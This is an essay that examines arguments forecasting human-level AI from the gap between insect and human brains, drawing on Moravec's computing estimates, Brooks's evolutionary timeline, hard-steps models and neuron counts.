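# From insect-level to human-level AI: how large is the step?

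## The claim, and the facts about brains and evolution it rests on

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that performs about as well as people on nearly all cognitive tasks. People have long guessed how far off it is by asking which animal current machines resemble. Around 1950, the psychologist William Grey Walter built wheeled "tortoises" that circled a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low, then drove in to recharge. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2000) put the tortoises about level with bacteria. He put the robots of the early 1990s, which could map a corridor as they drove along it, level with the tiniest fish or a middling insect.

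Some researchers draw a forecast from comparisons of this kind. Once machines match a simple animal, they argue, human-level AI should follow soon, because evolution needed little extra time, or brains little extra machinery, to get from one to the other. The argument has three premises:

1. AI has reached the level of an insect, or soon will.
2. The remaining distance to a human is small on some measure, such as years of evolution or number of nerve cells.
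3. AI covers that measure quickly.

Put together, they amount to a division:

time left = distance ÷ speed

Critics can dispute where AI stands now, how far that is from human level, or how fast AI is covering the distance. Those who hold that no machine yet matches a whole insect put AI's starting point further back. Others dispute the distance because they think that years or nerve cells are a poor measure of it, or that people have something a bigger animal brain would still lack. The record of how fast machine learning has caught up with people on particular tests is evidence about the speed.

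Moravec estimated that a 1999 personal computer matched an insect's nervous system and would need to be a million times more powerful to do the job of a human brain. That increase takes about twenty doublings. Computing power for a given price doubled roughly every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s, so at those rates the gap would close in twenty to thirty years. This is an estimate for hardware, and it applies to human-level AI only if suitable programs are ready at about the same time. Moravec expected they would be, because robots had made little progress during the decades when they ran on computers that performed a million instructions per second, and had improved once faster computers arrived.

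Distance and speed also have to be in the same unit. Moravec's doublings meet this requirement, since both are amounts of computing. A version in evolutionary time needs a conversion rate between years of evolution and years of engineering. Moravec offered one too, saying that the memory of large computers had grown about as much each decade as the largest nervous systems grew in a hundred million years, which is ten million times as fast. At that rate, engineering would cover the roughly 480 million years since the first insects in about 48 years. But the rate compares bits of memory with numbers of nerve cells, so it applies to ability only if ability grows in step with size.

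Whether it does is the main difficulty with the second premise, and chimpanzees show why. The review *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives an estimated 28 billion neurons (nerve cells) for a chimpanzee and about 86 billion for a human, a factor of three. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online essay, uses this similarity to support the argument. It says that human brains are mostly larger versions of chimpanzee brains, that this was enough to open an enormous gap in ability, and that the same could happen with AI. One can equally conclude that a measure that puts chimpanzees and people so close together misses most of what separates them. *bioanchors 2 electric bacilli*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against trusting any comparison of this sort, because such comparisons hide an unknown and probably large amount of complexity that anyone building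 such an AI would have to supply.

### Three meanings of "insect-level"

The first premise is ambiguous, because people use "insect-level" in three senses.

In one sense, a machine is insect-level if it has the computing power to match an insect's nervous system, measured in operations per second. By Moravec's figures, his 1999 computer qualified, whatever program it was running.

A machine can also match an insect at a chosen task without being able to do everything else the insect does. The factory vehicles that Moravec described follow a route by picking out a few landmarks along each stretch, much as an ant follows a scent trail. They also fail in similar ways. A shifted bar code or a blocked corridor disrupts the vehicle's navigation, and an ant can get stuck on a trail that has closed into a circle.

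The most demanding sense is that one machine does everything the insect does. Fairy wasps, about as long as three human hairs are wide, are a useful example because their repertoire is short. According to the neuroscientist Wulfila Gronenberg, in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021), the wasp can find a host, mate, lay eggs, walk and fly with fewer than 10,000 neurons. A honeybee would be harder to match. It navigates to and from feeding places several kilometres away, learns the colours, odours and shapes of flowers, and tells its nest mates where the food is (Pfeffer and Wolf, 2020, *Arthropod spatial cognition*).

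Research on simulating brains shows how much these senses can differ. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) found that a single graphics processor can now simulate a nervous system of insect size. Yet modellers have not reproduced the full behaviour of the millimetre-long roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, even though it has only about 300 neurons and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but the project has yet to make it follow chemical gradients, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn from experience, as the real worm does. As of December 2025, Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, knew of no validated working model of any brain.

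Part of the trouble is that a wiring diagram doesn't show all the ways neurons signal to each other. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and tracked how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. It often departed from what the anatomy predicts, because neurons also signal chemically outside their direct connections. This is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem, because an engineer wouldn't need to copy a worm's brain to build a machine that does what a worm does. But the worm does show that we can have enough computing power and still be unable to produce the behaviour.

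### Computing terms

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so five orders of magnitude are a factor of 100,000. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. A parameter is an adjustable number in a neural network. People often compare parameters, loosely, to synapses, the connections through which one nerve cell signals to another, since both set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training compute is the total number of operations used to adjust the parameters, and running compute is the number the finished model uses to do a task. By a common rule of thumb, a language model uses about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of its training text, and about two per parameter for each token when it runs. A model with 100 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens of training text would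 therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and about 2 × 10¹¹ to process one token afterwards.

Confusing running compute with training compute can throw a comparison with animals off by many orders of magnitude. A brain's moment-to-moment activity corresponds to running compute, while the nearest thing to training compute is the learning, or the evolution, that produced the brain. Even running compute, the easier of the two to estimate, is uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues give about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for simulating a mouse brain, but the web edition of the same work (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*) gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵, which is fifty to a hundred times as much.

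### Neurons, synapses and dates

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Event in evolution, and roughly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | about 6,200 | First animals with nervous systems: 550 to 600 million years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in one mapped brain | 54.5 million between those neurons | First insects: 480 million years ago |
| Honeybee (worker) | 810,000 to 960,000 | about 1 billion | First bees: 120 million years ago |
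| Mouse | about 70 million | 200 billion to 1 trillion | First mammals: 220 million years ago |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | no reliable count | Split between the human and chimpanzee lines: 6 to 7 million years ago |
| Human | about 86 billion (61 to 99 billion) | more than 100 trillion | First *Homo sapiens*: 300,000 years ago |

Of these six animals, only the worm and the fly have complete wiring diagrams. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reconstructed the neurons of one female fruit fly from electron microscope images. Their figure of 54.5 million synapses covers only those between reconstructed neurons; the whole brain has around 130 million. Another way to count neurons is to blend the brain into a soup and count the cell nuclei in it. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*,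 did this with fruit flies and found about 199,000 neurons, 43 per cent more than in the wiring diagram. For the honeybee, the lower figure in the table comes from Pfeffer and Wolf, and *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives the higher one.

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample supports an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other study he found used the same technique on five elderly women and supports a range of 61 to 73 billion. He found no clear explanation for the difference. Estimates of the number of synapses in the mouse brain vary even more. Multiplying the density and brain volume listed by Zanichelli and colleagues gives a little over 200 billion, while another figure in circulation is a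 trillion.

Most of this hardly matters for an argument about factors of 100,000. The choice of insect matters more. Pfeffer and Wolf give 1.2 million neurons for a cockroach, while Stolte reports about 90,000 brain cells for a desert harvester ant, fewer than a fruit fly has. The fairy wasp has fewer still, so these insects alone span two orders of magnitude. The unit also matters, because a human has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly but around two million times as many synapses.

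How large the step looks also depends on whether neuron counts are compared on a linear or a logarithmic scale. A fruit fly has almost none of the neurons a human has, but in orders of magnitude its count is nearly a third of the way from a worm's to a human's. The logarithmic scale suits a technology that grows by repeated doubling, because each factor of ten then takes about the same time as the last. People who call the remaining distance in neurons "small" are usually using this scale.

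More neurons do not guarantee a more capable animal, either. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. About 97.5 per cent were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps coordinate movement.

The dates are less certain than the counts. Nerve tissue rarely fossilises, so the age of the first nervous systems is partly inferred. Dorkenwald and colleagues place the first brains around half a billion years ago, with rudimentary nervous systems in still older animals. The date for insects comes from comparing the genes of living species; the oldest insect fossils are some 70 million years younger. Genetic estimates for the split from chimpanzees range a few million years either side of the figure above. The date for *Homo sapiens* is the age of the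 oldest known fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco.

### Insects are not human ancestors

Flies belong to a different line of descent from mice and people, so the order of the table doesn't mean that something like a fly evolved into something like a mouse and then a person. Relatives of the insects and early relatives of the vertebrates both appear in rocks about 520 million years old, so the two lines had split before then. Pfeffer and Wolf describe their last common ancestor as a sea creature without walking legs, whose paired appendages served as antennae or for swimming or filter-feeding. A honeybee alive today has as many years of evolution behind it as a person does.

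"From insect to human" compares two levels of ability. The comparison can be reasonable because separate lines of descent sometimes reach the same solution. Pfeffer and Wolf give the example of walking, which insects and mammals evolved independently. Both lift a leg only when it has reached the back of its stride and another leg has taken over its load. Engineers have since built the same rule into robots. Placing a whole animal on a single scale is harder. Pfeffer and Wolf rank the honeybee alongside the less capable fish and reptiles, and well below primates and crows.

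Humans did not evolve from insects, so the fossil record can't directly show how long evolution took to get from insect-level to human-level intelligence. To estimate that time, the argument from evolution needs a stand-in, an animal in the human lineage that was about as capable as an insect. In the vertebrate history that Moravec used as his guide, the stand-in is a very primitive fish with perhaps 100,000 neurons, which he dated to about 470 million years ago. We can only guess how such a fish's abilities compared with a bee's.

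## The argument from evolutionary time

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the best-known version of this argument in *Intelligence without Representation*, which he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991. Many of his colleagues were programming computers to reason and use language, and expected to add vision and movement later. Brooks wanted to start with simple robots that moved about and reacted to their surroundings, then add abilities in layers. He defended this order by pointing to how long each stage of evolution had taken. The dates below are his, and the last column, calculated from them, shows how much of the history of life was still to come at each point.

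| Event | Brooks's date (years ago) | Share of 3.5 billion years still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion | 100% |
| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion | 71% |
| First fish | 550 million | 16% |
| Insects | 450 million | 13% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 7% |
| Primates | 120 million | 3.4% |
| Predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 0.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 0.07% |
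| Writing | under 5,000 | 0.00014% |

Brooks concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are all "pretty simple" once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and keep itself alive. He thought these basic abilities were harder because they took up most of evolutionary time. By his dates, it took 87 per cent of that time to get from cells to insects and 13 per cent to get from insects to people.

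If AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, had reached the level of an insect after seventy years, the same proportions would put human-level AI about ten years later. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, however, Brooks expected machines recognisably as intelligent and conscious as people to take well over a hundred years. He can hold both views because the argument is only about proportions. If insect-level AI takes centuries, the remaining 13 per cent can still take decades.

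The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped invent LSTM, a widely used type of neural network, has given timescales for a similar argument. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay for Scientific American, he expected an AI as smart as a little animal "within not so many years", with human-level AI possible soon after monkey-level AI. Elsewhere he has put the delay between animal level and human level at "a few years or decades". He reasons that evolution took billions of years to produce such animals and only millions more to produce people, and that technology evolves faster than life does. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, two other prominent AI researchers, have made versions of the argument.

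Schmidhuber starts from a much more capable animal than Brooks does, and Axios (2017) quoted him giving a crow and a capuchin monkey as examples. The capuchin's ancestors split from ours roughly 40 million years ago, so the step from capuchin to human covers about a tenth of the time since the first insects. Even if he is right about monkeys, it doesn't follow that human-level AI will come soon after insect-level AI.

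### Time and effort

Brooks's 87 per cent depends on counting from the first cells. For most of that period there were no animals, and therefore no nerve cells, and evolution was producing such things as photosynthesis and the machinery of the cell. A roboticist can skip much of this. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that computers run on electricity, so building an intelligent machine does not require reinventing the chemistry that powers a cell.

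The estimate changes greatly if we count from the first nervous systems. If these appeared 600 million years ago and insects 480 million years ago, four times as much evolutionary time came after the first insects as before them. Seventy years of work to reach insect-level AI would then imply another 280 years to reach human level, instead of ten. We can't tell from the fossil record which starting point to use.

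The amount of searching evolution does in a million years also varies. It depends on how many new variants arise, and so on how many animals are alive and how quickly they breed. How strongly selection favours useful variants matters too, because most helpful mutations disappear by chance soon after they arise. If a mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a small fraction *s*, its chance of spreading through the whole population is only about 2*s*, a standard result in population genetics.

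The following example applies this to two imaginary populations over the same million years. The numbers are for illustration only.

| | Small fish | Human ancestor | Fish ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 100,000 | 100 |
| Length of a generation | 1 year | 25 years | 0.04 |
| Births in a million years | 10¹³ | 4 × 10⁹ | 2,500 |
| Helpful mutations, at one per billion births | 10,000 | 4 | 2,500 |
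| Advantage each one gives (*s*) | 0.1% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Helpful mutations that spread | 20 | 0.4 | 50 |
| Neurons per animal | 100,000 | 50 billion | 0.000002 |
| Neurons × years lived | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0002 |

The fish did 2,500 times as much searching as the human line if we count births, but only 50 times as much if we count improvements that lasted. Either way, the human stretch took even less effort than its length in years suggests, which supports Brooks. But the count of lasting improvements is sensitive to *s*. If cleverness gave the fish an advantage of only 0.001 per cent, just 0.2 of its helpful mutations would spread, fewer than in the human line. The last row of the table also counts against Brooks, because by that measure the human line took 5,000 times as much effort as the fish. This measure is closer to the computation an engineer would need, since larger brains take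 more computation to simulate.

The real differences in population are larger still. Shulman and Bostrom use figures of 10¹⁹ insects alive today and fewer than ten million humans before farming. If an insect generation lasts a year and a human one 25 years, as many insects live and die in eight seconds as our ancestors did in six million years. None of those insects was an ancestor of ours, so this compares the amount of evolutionary search and is weak evidence of how much was needed.

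Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to repeat the whole search on a computer. They assumed 10²⁵ neurons across all the animals alive at one time, and a billion years of evolution simulated in one year. Their estimate was between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how much detail the simulation of a neuron needs, although their inputs multiply out to at least 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Computers had recently been taking 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so a century at that rate would bring them to about 10³¹ FLOP/s, still short of 10³⁴.

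Engineers could do much better than blindly repeating evolution, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. A bigger brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often worked against it. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but saw no good way to tell which.

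This both helps and hurts Brooks's argument. If selection hardly ever rewarded intelligence, the hundreds of millions of years between the first insects and the first people may exaggerate how hard the step is. But the long period before insects then can't show that movement and perception are hard, and intelligence may have evolved quickly in the last few million years only because selection for it had become unusually strong. Evolution also tested animals in a complete physical world that already existed, while engineers have to simulate a world or build robots. Shulman and Bostrom thought a simple artificial world would probably be enough, though they acknowledged that a sceptic could disagree.

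More generally, the late steps may have been quick because of what earlier evolution had already built, rather than because they were simple. Human evolution since the split from chimpanzees started with an ape that already had a large brain, hands, a long childhood and a social life. Its genes contained instructions for growing all this, and small changes to those instructions could produce a larger or differently organised brain. An engineer has to reproduce this earlier work to benefit from it. A machine might match a bee's behaviour with a design that cannot be extended in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom make this point with chess programs, which beat people but use methods that do not carry over easily to other tasks.

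### Why a very improbable step can look quick

Even if we could measure evolutionary effort perfectly, an observer selection effect would still be a problem, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where human-level intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with two possibilities. In one, there is a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and evolution follows it on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that evolution produces one on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both cases, everyone who looks into the history of their own species finds that evolution produced human-level intelligence.

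One might hope that the speed of a step would still reveal how hard it was. The physicist Brandon Carter showed in 1983 why this can fail. Suppose a step takes *T* years on average, and a planet stays habitable for only *W* years, far less than *T*. The chance of the step happening in any one year is about 1/*T*, and the chance of its happening at all is about *W*/*T*. Now consider only the planets where it did happen. The chance that it happened in a particular year is:

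(1/*T*) ÷ (*W*/*T*) = 1/*W*

The difficulty, *T*, has cancelled out. If only one step is needed, it happens on average halfway through the habitable period, whether its expected time is a hundred billion years or a hundred trillion.

The economist Robin Hanson gave a more concrete version when he developed the model in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998). Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about people who succeed. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful run, they take about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. We can guess which two locks were easy, but the other three look alike. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would average only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in successful runs.

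Carter called steps like these "hard", meaning that they were necessary for our existence but unlikely to happen in the time available. If several must happen in order, they tend to be evenly spaced. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time of step *m* out of *n* as:

*m* × *W* ÷ (*n* + 1)

We can therefore estimate the number of hard steps from how late humans appeared. Carter originally assumed that Earth would be habitable for ten billion years, which put humans near the middle and suggested only one or two hard steps. Later estimates of the habitable period are closer to five or six billion years, which puts humans about 80 per cent of the way through and makes four steps the best fit. Watson (2008) had also estimated four, while Carter's own update was called *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Much larger numbers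 don't fit. Hanson calculated that with seven steps, only 21 per cent of planets that produced intelligent life would have done so as early as Earth did.

If there were five hard steps and the appearance of humans was the last, then under the model the other four should be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them fell within the 6 or 7 million years since our ancestors split from chimpanzees is about 0.6 per cent, which agrees with Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that this period probably contains at most one hard step. For the 480 million years since the first insects, the chance is 36 per cent, or 20 per cent if there were only three hard steps in total. So under the model, a long series of very improbable steps between insect and human is unlikely, but one or two are possible.

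A single hard step is enough to invalidate Brooks's inference. He treats the few million years of human evolution as the time that language and reason needed, but those years cover only the one lineage that succeeded. If human-level intelligence was a hard step, many other lineages had failed to take it over hundreds of millions of years. The time since the chimpanzee split then doesn't measure how likely the step was, just as the time between buying a winning lottery ticket and the draw doesn't measure the odds of winning.

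The recent past may also include more hard steps than this calculation allows. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall modelled catastrophes that can undo a step. On planets where intelligence evolves despite these catastrophes, the steps can come in quick succession. They found that if catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps will cluster towards the present, and that the growing complexity of the past 500 million years could reflect steps that earlier work overlooked.

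How strongly our existence counts as evidence depends on a dispute in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms; if tails, a thousand. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Before you know your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because only one person in a hundred would be in those rooms after tails. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people in them. Tails therefore starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

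SIA strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more people like us. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, it multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh any evidence from biology. They recognised that many people would object to settling an empirical question this way. Under SSA, if we count only intelligent observers, our existence is equally likely whether or not intelligence evolves easily, so we need other evidence.

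Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend a method that multiplies the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking you out from everyone who exists. In a universe with more people, the first probability rises and the second falls in proportion, so the method does not automatically favor universes with large populations. Brewer and colleagues conclude that even the early appearance of life on Earth does not rule out life being rare. Unless one accepts SIA, then, we can infer little about how hard it was for evolution to produce us from the fact that it did.

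### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter reasoned from the coincidence that humans appeared about 4.6 billion years after Earth formed, which is close to the roughly 5.6 billion years that Earth will probably be habitable in all. He argued that if intelligence normally evolved much faster than that, we should have found ourselves on a younger planet, and he could think of no reason for a long delay. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that there was a delay because Earth was unfit for people for most of its history.

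Mills and colleagues' main example is oxygen. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's atmospheric oxygen. Oxygen did not reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Fire needs more, about 88 per cent of today's level. Complex cells and animals needed less, but they too could not appear until there was some oxygen. Mills and colleagues argue that life and the planet changed each other at a slow but perhaps predictable pace, and that each new kind of organism appeared some time after conditions allowed it.

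Supporters of hard steps usually reply that the important steps happened only once, which suggests that they were improbable. Mills and colleagues give other explanations. Other lineages may have taken the same steps, earlier or in parallel, and died out without leaving a trace. For instance, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants and algae. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. The first lineage to take a step may also have prevented others from following by occupying the available niches or changing the environment.

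This would make human-level intelligence less improbable than Carter thought, but Brooks's argument still fails. If the first three billion years of his timeline passed largely because the atmosphere was not yet suitable, their length reflects a chemical delay that robotics does not face and is not evidence that movement and perception are hard.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and its defenders have found weaknesses in the alternative. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson objects that the alternative doesn't explain why the steps are evenly spaced. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the billion or so that Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this match, which Hanson thinks would otherwise be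 a remarkable coincidence.

Watson combines the two approaches. He keeps the hard steps but allows for long delays after them while the planet changes. With a total delay of 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three. He suggests that these were photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. He includes humans because he sees no basic reason why a species capable of technology could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. The case for humans is weaker than the case for photosynthesis, since large brains may have needed a long time to develop.

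Astronomers may eventually be able to test this. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be very rare on other Earth-like planets if oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, but common on those that are old enough if Mills and colleagues are right. Such observations would be at best indirect evidence about the step from insects to humans, however, because an oxygen-rich planet might have no life more intelligent than an insect.

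### Crows, octopuses and apes

Better evidence about that step comes from clever animals that are not our ancestors. An observer selection effect guarantees that our own line of descent contains everything needed to produce us, but not that similar abilities evolved in other lineages. If they did, those abilities are probably not wildly improbable.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and deceive thieves to keep food hidden from them. A captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants,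 whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

Great apes add less evidence than one might expect. Chimpanzees are probably as clever as any of these animals, but their lineage split from ours only 6 or 7 million years ago. Much of their intelligence comes from ancestors we share, so the selection effect applies to it as well.

The independent cases are good evidence that evolution can get from a very simple nervous system to the intelligence of a crow without extraordinary luck. That is much of the distance from insect to human, and I would count it as better support for Brooks than his own dates, except that a step can be hard without requiring extraordinary luck.

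Evolution acted on enormous populations over hundreds of millions of years, so a step that evolution can produce may still be very difficult for engineers.

The animals also have more in common than their separate histories suggest. Eyes evolved many times, but humans, octopuses and flies all build them with related light-sensitive proteins and some of the same controlling genes, which they inherited from a shared ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom warn that something equally obscure in that ancestor's nervous system may have made later intelligence possible, and may have been very unlikely to evolve. We also don't know whether the brain of a crow or an octopus could evolve to be much more intelligent.

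All of this evidence comes from animals below human-level intelligence. In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three possible explanations for the pattern, but we can't tell which is right from the animal evidence alone. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the last step to it from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus may be hard, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain.

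Only one lineage has produced open-ended language, in which people can combine words without limit and talk about things that are absent or imaginary. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that evolving such language was one of the two great obstacles in the history of life, along with evolving the genetic code. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to develop together. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that this is difficult.

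Language may instead be unique because the first species to have it outcompeted any potential rivals. Mills and colleagues point out that other human-like species, such as the Neanderthals, may have died out because of competition from ours. This could explain why we have no rivals today, but not why no animal developed language in the hundreds of millions of years before humans existed. For most of that time, though, the necessary brains may not have existed either.

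Even if language was a hard step for evolution, engineers don't have to take it the same way. Evolution had to produce the first language without an example to copy, whereas today's language models learn from text that people have written.

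## The argument from brain size and computing power

Years of evolution are hard to convert into years of engineering, but the computing power of brains and machines can be compared directly. If we can estimate how many operations per second a brain is equivalent to, we can place an insect, a person and a computer on one scale, and use the growth of computing to estimate how fast machines are moving along it. Moravec used a scale like this, based on a single piece of tissue, to estimate that a human brain had a million times the computing power of a 1999 computer.

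### From one retina to a whole brain

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million neurons. A million nerve fibres run from it to the brain, and each one signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image. Robot vision programs had to find edges and movement too, so engineers knew what the job cost on a computer. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, reasoned as follows:

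1. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
2. The retina makes about a million detections, ten times a second. Matching it takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

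The first two steps depend on what the retina achieves, not on how its cells do it. When a critic suggested that structures inside each neuron might do extra computing, Moravec replied that a 1,000-MIPS computer could do the retina's job regardless, so his estimate already accounted for them. This approach also keeps the estimate low. Divided among the brain's 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

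The third step assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing per cubic millimetre as the retina. Anders Sandberg doubted this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which prints objections from Hanson and others with Moravec's answers. He wrote that the retina is flat and regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He also tried comparing the number of neurons instead of volume. By that measure a brain equals only 1,000 to 10,000 retinas, which lowers the estimate to 1 million to 10 million MIPS, though Sandberg concluded, apparently by mistake, that it should go up. When he instead counted the signals that pass between groups of cortical neurons, he got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec preferred volume because evolution can grow one large neuron as easily as two small ones from the same material.

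These estimates span four orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every year, it grows tenfold in 3.3 years, so the whole range shifts the date by only about 13 years.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) uses chess to check its estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured the fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

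### Moravec's ladder

The same yardstick gives a figure for any nervous system, and Moravec arranged the figures as a ladder for robots to climb.

| Level | MIPS | What a robot at this level could do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 10 to 100 | Follow a few chosen landmarks | 1990s |
| Small fish | 1,000 | Build a detailed 3D map of its surroundings | 2000 |
| Lizard | 5,000 | Do almost any simple chore, exactly as programmed | 2010 |
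| Mouse | 100,000 | Learn from reward and punishment | about 2020 |
| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearse actions in a mental simulation | about 2030 |
| Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalise | about 2040 |

He allowed about four decades for the climb. Hardware for the top rung would be cheap sooner, in the 2020s, and the time it takes to close a gap in hardware follows from a short formula:

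years = log(ratio) ÷ log(annual growth)

Closing Moravec's millionfold gap takes 6 ÷ 0.301 ≈ 20 years if computing power doubles every year, and 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 years if it doubles every 18 months. High-end personal computers were just reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000, ten times the starting power that a millionfold gap implies, but starting from there shortens the estimates by only three to five years.

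Moravec's claim that machines were "re-evolving mind" ten million times faster than evolution came from a separate comparison of bits of memory with neurons. Computers had a few hundred bits around 1940, 100,000 by 1955 and millions by 1965. The largest nervous systems reached the same numbers of neurons about 570, 470 and 370 million years ago. He acknowledged that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary. A different match would change which animal a given computer corresponds to, but not the relative speed.

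### How the dates turned out

Most of Moravec's hardware forecasts came true. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated the human brain's speed at 10¹³ operations a second and expected a supercomputer to match it before 2010. Supercomputers had done so by 2008. He later raised his estimate to 10¹⁴ and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a graphics card for games that went on sale in 2020 for $1,499, does roughly that many simple operations a second, though only on work that can be split into many parallel pieces. His memory forecast was too high. He expected 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) to be standard by 2005, when a typical new personal computer had a gigabyte or less.

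The robots came much later than the hardware. Moravec expected person-sized "universal robots" that could do almost any simple chore by 2010. Computers with 5,000 MIPS were cheap by then, but the household robots on sale mostly vacuumed floors. He had correctly predicted that vacuum cleaners would come first, but he was wrong to place abstract reasoning last, after bodily skills. Language models were writing essays and computer code before anyone could buy a robot that did general housework, which is an example of Moravec's paradox.

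Some of the 1998 commentators had warned that speed would not be enough. Włodzisław Duch recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had also promised great speed, measured in logical inferences per second, but had produced little. Hanson asked why, if computing power sets the pace, it would not be better to dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

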